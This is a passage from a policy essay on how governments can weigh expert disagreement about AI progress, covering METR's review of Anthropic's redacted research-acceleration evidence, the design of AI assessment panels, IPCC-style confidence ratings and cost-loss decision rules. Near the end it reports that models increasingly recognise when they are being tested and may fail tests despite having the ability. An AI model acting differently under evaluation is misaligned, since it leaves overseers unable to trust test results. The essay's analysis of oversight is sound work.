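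METR disclosed further reasons for caution. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that donations fund METR and that AI companies give it free use of their models. The article appeared as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, when news of rapid progress could benefit the company.

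An evaluator may also review withheld evidence without judging whether it should have been withheld. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February report, relied partly on non-public evidence but did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. Readers could easily assume that METR had approved the omission as well as the conclusion.

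METR's judgement could still be wrong. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face is discussing becoming an evaluator for Anthropic, so it has a stake in the subject, but the point is sound. No other team can repeat the November assessment from what METR published. A second evaluator with the same access could show whether the twofold figure depends on how one small group read the data.

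### What a list of redactions adds

METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Readers of that notice know that METR had grounds other than the benchmark index, and that critics of the index have answered only part of the case. Without it, they would take the index for METR's main evidence and might dismiss the conclusion after finding faults in the index.

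Officials can also use the list to request specific evidence. A ministry that knows Anthropic has an analysis of bottlenecks can ask for that document, while a general demand for "all relevant data" would let the company choose what to hand over. If Anthropic later publishes figures on algorithmic progress, readers can check them against what METR said in 2026.

A list of redacted subjects does not show which way the evidence points. Mowshowitz thinks METR implies that the redacted material makes a stronger case for acceleration than the public part. METR writes more cautiously that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. The safer reading is that the hidden evidence persuaded METR but did not settle the matter. Someone who assumes every redaction hides alarming news is substituting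 their own expectations for the missing evidence.

### When openness misleads

Some philosophers doubt that publishing more always helps people decide whom to trust. In *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 lectures for the BBC, Onora O'Neill argued that deception damages trust more than secrecy does. Publishing information ends secrecy but may not reduce deception, since people may write more guardedly when they know the public will read their words. It can also give readers more material than they can sort or assess. O'Neill wanted institutions to give people information they could check.

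An accurate figure from OpenAI illustrates her concern. The company reported that its agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this measures running time. For each eight-hour day a person worked, agents ran for a combined 24.8 hours, with many running at the same time. A legislator could easily conclude that AI was doing three quarters of OpenAI's research, but an agent that ran all night and achieved nothing would also raise the figure.

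Experts often act on reasons that only other experts can follow. C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022) that if experts must justify themselves to everyone, some will offer simpler reasons that are not their real ones, and others will stop doing what they cannot explain in public. He does not reject transparency, which exposes corruption and bias, but he thinks it also deprives the public of some of the experts' skill.

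His argument suggests a risk in requiring AI companies to publish a single measure of how much AI has sped up their research. Lines of code would be an obvious choice because anyone can understand them, but Anthropic already says they exaggerate the gain. Staff who knew regulators were watching that number would have a reason to raise or lower it. Much of what METR learned came from interviews and from measures with several possible interpretations, which are hard to reduce to one number.

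Neither Nguyen nor O'Neill gives companies a good reason to hide their evidence from every qualified critic. Nguyen's worry is about explaining expert reasons to people who lack the expertise, but university researchers who study AI have it. O'Neill's standard is that people should be able to check an institution's claims, which counts against the redactions. The stronger arguments for secrecy in this dispute concern misuse and rival developers, and they apply much more to publication than to confidential review.

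The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. Legislators could then read the full assessment without publishing it, which would answer part of the company's objection. But they would be novices, and even the specialists who had already seen the evidence disagreed about it, so legislators would need their own experts to help them assess it.

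## How governing bodies can weigh disagreement and decide

Most legislators rely on assessment bodies to interpret evidence and seldom hire individual specialists to do it. These bodies are panels or institutions that review research for governments and report where experts agree and disagree. They differ in how they choose experts and handle dissent. Officials who read their reports must still decide what to do while the experts disagree.

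### How five assessments handle disagreement

Since mid-2025, five public assessments have considered how far AI may advance. California's governor commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and an OECD staff working paper, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), both came out in February 2026. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) followed in June. In July, the UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first findings in its *Preliminary Report*.

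| Body | Who chooses the experts | What happens to dissent | What readers learn about interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Over 30 countries and organisations nominate advisers, and the chair appoints the writers | The chair decides, and advisers may add a footnote or appendix | Writers' affiliations |
| UN scientific panel | The Secretary-General proposes 40 members and the General Assembly appoints them | The founding resolution left the procedure open | Members' backgrounds |
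| OECD | OECD staff, with comments from national delegations | It becomes a scenario, without names or probabilities | Names and institutions of outside experts |
| UK Government Office for Science | The office, with the AI Security Institute and the technology ministry | It becomes a scenario, without names or probabilities | The sectors the experts came from |
| California working group | The governor chose three leaders, who brought in colleagues | The group published a summary of objections, without names | Affiliations of writers and most reviewers |

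Governments nominate the Safety Report's advisers but do not control its text. The rules for the first edition, which the UK government published in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), give the chair, Yoshua Bengio, the final say on wording. An adviser who still objects to the near-final draft can have the objection printed, but the rules do not mention this option for the writers. The rules call for transparency about contributors' interests. The 2026 edition lists where its writers work, but an affiliation doesn't show whether a writer owns shares in an AI company or consults for one. Eighteen companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, reviewed a draft, and the writers were free to reject their comments.

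Readers can easily mistake a report's contributors for supporters of everything in it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* carries a notice that it does not necessarily represent the views of its chair or of any individual writer. Sayash Kapoor helped to write it, and his Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser. Both doubt forecasts of sudden transformation, so sceptics took part, but they may not accept every claim in the report.

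Governor Gavin Newsom of California chose Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, to lead his state's review. Their group published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 comments. The final version summarises the objections the group accepted and those it rejected, and lists what changed. It reports, for example, that commenters disagreed about whether a law should single out models by how much computation was used to train them, although everyone who raised the subject thought this measure had serious flaws.

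The summary leaves out who made each argument. Some commenters objected to comparing AI companies with tobacco companies, arguing that AI companies already publish safety reports and invite outsiders to attack their models. An official would weigh that objection differently if it came from a university rather than an AI company, and at least a quarter of the comments came from business.

### What scenarios leave out

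Hobbs and colleagues turned expert disagreement into four scenarios for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If progress stalls, AI in 2030 can quickly do many tasks that take people hours. If it continues, AI can do many professional tasks that take people a month. The experts they consulted had little confidence in their own ability to predict the pace of progress. Hobbs and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too weak to discount any of the four.

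The Government Office for Science describes five scenarios, in which progress slows, continues or takes off. None of them includes progress stopping, which the OECD paper had called plausible four months earlier. A department that tested its plans only against the British scenarios would not learn how they would fare if AI stopped improving. It might sign a long contract for computing power that it would no longer need.

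Readers can infer little about a scenario's likelihood from its inclusion, because of how the office builds its sets. For the first set, in 2023, staff gave each of five uncertainties two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They discarded the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five that were most diverse and informative. The experts could therefore have included a future that nearly all of them thought improbable. The 2026 set follows the same general method, with six uncertainties and new evidence.

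Scenarios also go out of date. The OECD paper uses information up to October 2025, and its scenario for stalled progress assumes AI stays at roughly that level. On software tests, at least, progress has continued. By November 2026 leading systems had time horizons of about a working week, roughly what the paper's "slows" scenario describes for 2030, when AI would handle well-defined tasks that take people hours or days. This comparison leaves out robots, social skills and reliability, which the OECD paper also considers. Even so, an official should ask how old the evidence behind a scenario is before using it.

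### The same people in different rooms

Bengio chairs the Safety Report and, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page, co-chairs the UN panel. He also reviewed the California draft and contributed to the OECD paper. Hobbs and colleagues thank nine outside experts for substantial contributions, seven of whom also served the Safety Report as chair or senior advisers. The Safety Report drew on the OECD's scenarios, and the California group took much of its account of AI's abilities from the Safety Report's first edition.

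Advisory panels on AI share members for a good reason, since few people have both the expertise and the willingness to serve. But experts who depend on one another add less evidence than their number suggests, and so do panels that share members. An official who reads in five documents from such panels that the pace of AI progress is highly uncertain has heard closer to one or two independent opinions. A government that wants a second opinion could ask a panel with no shared members to assess the same evidence.

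### Who pays for the UN panel

When the General Assembly approved the UN panel in February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres promised "rigorous, independent scientific insight" (Euronews, 2026). The panel still lacked the rules that would secure that independence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution that left open how the panel would make its rules of procedure.

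The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that the panel publish notes of dissent. It also suggested that an advisory council be able to amend the text and approve the final report by a two-thirds majority if it could not reach consensus. Published dissents would help officials see who disagreed and why. The voting rule was meant to win political support, so there is a risk that a majority could use it to soften a finding the scientists stood by.

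Critics have since focused on the panel's funding. Tech Policy Press reports in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that three high-income governments and a private fund with roots in technology wealth support the panel, which itself warns that a few rich countries and firms hold too much power over AI. In September 2026 the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after a newspaper investigated the panel's ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, Ahmed (2026) reports in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*.

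Readers need to know about such ties to allow for them, though the ties do not show that any finding is wrong. Tech Policy Press compares three disclosure systems. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, collects confidential forms for a committee to review. Only the European system lets outsiders look up a particular expert. For AI, a useful form would ask about shares, consulting fees, research grants and free access to models, and would also ask critics of AI companies about their funding.

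### Rating evidence and agreement separately

When an assessment calls a question "uncertain", a reader cannot tell whether researchers lack data or have plenty of data and disagree about its meaning. The IPCC's 2010 guidance to its authors distinguishes these cases. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate agreement among experts as low, medium or high. They can then combine the ratings into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. Where they can estimate a probability, they use fixed terms, such as "likely" for at least 66%.

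An AI panel that adopted the scale might rate some claims about limits like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Language models working without tools lose track of long, exact procedures | Robust | High |
| Scaling up current approaches will not produce general intelligence | Limited | Medium to high |
| Gains on software tests carry over only weakly to office work | Medium | Low |
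| Shortages of chips or human judgement will stop AI from speeding up its own development | Limited, and mostly private | Low |

Each combination calls for a different response. Most surveyed researchers support the claim about general intelligence, but it concerns models that nobody has built, so their agreement may come from a shared assumption. People who disagree about office work have seen many of the same figures and read them differently, so measurements inside workplaces would help more than another benchmark. For the claim about AI research, the most useful step is to get access to the companies' data. A single rating of "medium confidence" or "low confidence" would hide these differences.

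How well the scale works depends on the people who apply it. An outside review of the IPCC in 2010 found that some authors had expressed high confidence in statements with little evidence, and that some of these statements were too vague to refute. The IPCC's guidance also warns that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. It suggests that authors write down their own ratings before discussing them, much as participants in Burgman's workshops first made private estimates.

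Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, cites critics who think the search for consensus leads the IPCC to favour outcomes it can quantify and play down extreme ones. He points out that AI experts disagree most about the extreme risks. Even with separate ratings, an AI panel that reported only what everyone accepted would leave out the possibilities that emergency officials most need to consider.

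### Could a conference build consensus?

Bommasani thinks the Safety Report summarises evidence well, but that nobody in AI policy does the separate job of forming a consensus. He suggests giving that job to NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, which drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. He proposes a standing working group, a track for papers that try to resolve conflicting evidence, and public debates with surveys of researchers before and after the conference. He would start with technical questions that laws already depend on, such as which tests of a model's abilities are trustworthy and how to decide which models a law covers.

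Experts disagree widely about AI. Bommasani cites some who say it will replace all human labour by 2027 and others who consider it an important but normal technology. He argues that this division need not rule out consensus, because climate scientists also disagreed fiercely before years of work through the IPCC produced one. The comparison is of limited help to a government with a decision to make, because the IPCC has produced six main assessments in 37 years, while leading AI models change within months. In the project Karger described, opponents also barely moved closer to agreement after spending months on the arguments.

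His other replies are stronger. People who disagree about the future can still agree on better ways to measure it, or on a procedure for reducing their uncertainty. For example, he says that experts who disagree about how dangerous openly available models are commonly agree that the relevant question is how much risk these models add to what existing technology already allows. This kind of agreement would help an official more than a joint forecast, because neither sceptics nor enthusiasts can easily dismiss the result of a test they both endorsed beforehand.

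Bommasani worries that several groups working in parallel would fragment the effort, but a second group can help a novice by exposing the first one's mistakes. NeurIPS also depends heavily on money from the AI industry. Bommasani acknowledges this and thinks the conference could manage it as it manages reviewers' conflicts of interest. But a conference cannot step aside from its main sponsors the way a reviewer can from a single paper.

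### A figure from a withdrawn study

Careful panels help only if officials consult them, or at least check figures before using them. On 25 September 2025, Ekaterina Zaharieva, the EU's research commissioner, said that "in materials science, AI could drive patent filings up by almost 40%". She was preparing to launch a strategy for AI in science, and the EU had set aside nearly €100 million for projects in that field in 2026 and 2027.

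Science|Business traced the figure to a paper that a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted in December 2024. The paper reported that a company's scientists who used AI discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings, and the paper was no longer available when Zaharieva spoke four months later. A Commission spokesperson did not deny that the paper was her source. The materials scientists the journalists consulted knew of no other study that could be the source, and the article the Commission offered instead did not mention patents.

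A search for the paper's title would probably have turned up the scandal within minutes. The spokesperson's answer suggests that either nobody had recorded which study the number came from or the Commission did not want to say. Requiring peer review would not have been the right safeguard, because much good AI research appears before review, and the Safety Report's rules accept unreviewed work. A simpler routine would have caught this error. For every figure in a speech, a named person reads the original source, checks whether anyone has withdrawn or disputed it, and looks for a second study with a similar result. If there is none, the minister can say so or drop the figure.

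### When the dispute does not matter

An official doesn't always need to know which expert is right. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L, and let p be the probability that the loss will occur without it. Doing nothing costs p × L on average, so the precaution is worth taking when

p × L > C, which is the same as p > C/L

For example, a health ministry may be deciding whether to protect hospitals against an AI-run attack that would cost €1 billion. One adviser believes AI agents cannot carry out such attacks unaided and puts the probability of this loss over the next three years at 2%. Another puts it at 25%.

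| Adviser | Average loss without the precaution | If it costs €10 million (C/L = 1%) | If it costs €100 million (C/L = 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | €20 million | Worth taking | Not worth taking |
| 25% | €250 million | Worth taking | Worth taking |

If the precaution costs €10 million, both advisers should support it, and the ministry doesn't need to resolve their disagreement. At €100 million, the decision depends on which adviser is right. Above €250 million, both should oppose it. The ministry should therefore estimate the ratio of the precaution's cost to the loss it would prevent (C/L) before it spends months trying to settle the technical question.

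Even at €100 million, the ministry can decide without settling which adviser is right. If w is the weight it gives the more worried adviser, its own probability is 2% + 23% × w, which passes 10% when w is about 35%. Equal weights give 13.5%, so the ministry should pay. If weighting the advisers by their performance on earlier questions had given the sceptic 80% of the weight, the probability would be 6.6%, and the ministry should not pay.

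These figures must be probabilities of the loss, not of AI becoming capable of causing it. An adviser who sees a 25% chance that AI will be capable of such attacks, and a 50% chance that criminals would then use it for them, should put the probability of the loss at 12.5%. If the precaution would prevent only half the loss, the probability needed to justify it doubles, and the €10 million version only breaks even on the sceptic's estimate.

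### Where the rule runs into trouble

Experts often dispute the size of the loss as much as its probability. If estimates of the loss from the hospital attack ran from €1 billion to €10 billion, the €100 million precaution would need a probability of 10% at the low estimate and 1% at the high one, and the advisers' disagreement about AI might no longer matter. For human extinction, L is so large that the rule would justify almost any precaution, even at the 0.1% probability that Karger's sceptics gave. The conclusion would then depend almost entirely on a very small number that nobody can test. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of AI causing extinction are too unreliable to guide policy, since there are no past cases or accepted theory to base them on.

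The Government Office for Science defends its scenarios by arguing, more broadly, that calculating probabilities cannot resolve deep uncertainty. But a ministry that refuses to name a probability still acts as if it had one. If it declines the €100 million precaution to save money, it is acting as though the chance of the attack were below 10%. Writing down an estimate at least lets others challenge it.

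The rule also treats the choice as final, although some choices are easier to undo than others. A government can repeal a reporting requirement, but nobody can recall published model weights once people have copied them. When two options look about equal, officials have a reason to prefer the one they can reverse. Precautions can be hard to reverse too. The California group uses the early internet to show that first design decisions can persist long after people recognise their faults. A licensing system can create companies and officials who depend on it.

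False alarms do harm that budgets leave out. A government that acts on threats with a 10% probability should expect about nine in ten of them never to materialise, even if its estimates are perfect, and the public will notice those nine. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of any. The caution may have been reasonable, but people who doubt warnings about AI still cite it. If each false alarm makes hospitals slower to follow the next instruction, C is higher than the price of the equipment. A ministry can limit the damage by publishing its probability when it acts, so that people can later judge the decision by what the ministry knew at the time.

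### Waiting, or acting so that evidence appears

Some policymakers would wait for stronger evidence. Newsom took a version of this position in September 2024, when he vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, arguing that regulation should rest on empirical analysis of where AI systems were heading. The case for waiting is strongest when a test can soon settle the dispute. In the hospital example with equal weights, the ministry's best choice costs €100 million. If it could learn at once which adviser's probability was right, it would spend €100 million half the time and accept an average loss of €20 million the other half. That averages €60 million, so the information would be worth up to €40 million.

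If that information takes a year to arrive and the danger is spread evenly over three years, the hospitals face an average loss of about €45 million while the ministry waits. Adding what the ministry would expect to pay afterwards brings the total to about €102 million, slightly more than acting at once would cost. This estimate assumes that the study answers the question completely, which few studies would do.

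In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper and two colleagues accept that policy needs evidence but argue that too high a standard leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. They recall that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation. Since AI companies hold much of the relevant information, Casper and his colleagues want the first rules to make developers produce and share it. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI similarly warns that governments may get clear evidence only after their chance to act has passed.

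Their argument is persuasive for rules that cost little and produce information, such as registering large models or reporting serious incidents. It gives less support to expensive restrictions, because the same reasoning could justify acting on any danger that nobody has yet observed. The tobacco comparison also has limits. Bommasani and colleagues use it too, but they say they do not mean to suggest that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco companies, and they note that many AI companies have asked for transparency.

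People who want to wait for more evidence can often accept such rules, because the rules will provide that evidence. The California group recommended disclosure, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harm, without endorsing any particular bill. In September 2025 the state passed a law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

### Precautions that suit several futures

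In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that experts hold incompatible views of AI's future, so a policy designed for one view may do harm if another is right. They recommend resilience, or strengthening society's ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. They oppose trying to confine powerful AI to a few trusted companies, because that concentrates power and creates single points of failure.

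In the hospital example, suppose that €30 million would buy tested backups and staff training that cut the loss by 60%. The average total cost of each option, in millions of euros, would be:

| Option | If 2% is right | If 25% is right | With equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20 | 250 | 135 |
| Backups and training | 38 | 130 | 84 |
| Full protection | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Backups and training are not the cheapest option under either adviser's figure, but they cost at most €30 million more than the cheapest. Full protection could cost up to €80 million more, and doing nothing up to €150 million more. If the two figures get equal weight, backups and training are the best choice. They would also help against human hackers and power failures, which the table leaves out.

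The result depends on the assumption that backups and training prevent 60% of the loss. With equal weights, they beat full protection only if they prevent more than about 48%. People who expect AI to advance suddenly doubt that ordinary defences would hold, so the experts may end up disagreeing about the strength of the defences instead of AI's abilities. But the strength of the defences is easier to study, because a ministry can stage a mock attack on a hospital this year.

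### Commitments that depend on a test result

A government can also decide in advance what it will do if AI passes a particular test. In 2024 Holden Karnofsky, a researcher who later joined Anthropic, set out "if-then commitments", under which a developer must put specified protections in place or stop if its model shows a dangerous ability. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, many of which include such thresholds. In May 2025 Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a level that required them.

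Such commitments appeal to both sides of a dispute over limits. Suppose the ministry promises to spend the €100 million only if AI agents break into a realistic copy of a hospital network, and suppose they will succeed only if the danger is real. A sceptic who sees a 2% chance of a break-in expects the promise to cost €2 million. It would be odd for someone confident that AI cannot do the job to refuse. The worried adviser gets a guarantee that the ministry will not reopen the whole debate when the result arrives.

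The trigger must leave enough time to put protections in place. Suppose a government fears agents able to do a month's work, about 160 hours, and needs nine months to prepare. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they will grow nearly sixfold in that time, so the trigger should be about 28 hours. If they double every seven months, it should be about 66 hours. The latest reported horizon, 40 hours, lies between the two, so people who disagree about the pace of progress would also disagree about whether the government should already have started. The lower trigger is the cautious choice, and policymakers can use the threshold rule to check whether it justifies the extra cost.

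The California group recommends asking when officials can first measure a quantity, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. Training computation does well on these criteria, since developers can estimate it before training begins, but it is a poor guide to what a model can do. Test results are more relevant but are available only once the model exists. The EU's AI Act combines approaches. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk above a set amount of training computation, and a scientific panel can raise alerts about other models that may pose such risk.

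Somebody also has to decide whether the result has occurred. Anthropic and METR interpreted a threshold for automated research differently, even though Anthropic had written it. A law should therefore name the test, the people who run it and the person who declares the result. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a model that fails may still have the ability. An official should not treat one failed attempt as proof that the limit holds.

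A government that adopts a burdensome precaution can also write into the law that the precaution will lapse on a set date unless AI has passed the agreed test by then. If sceptics are right about AI's limits, the precaution will end without their having to win another political fight. A government that wants to keep it will have to show that AI passed the test.
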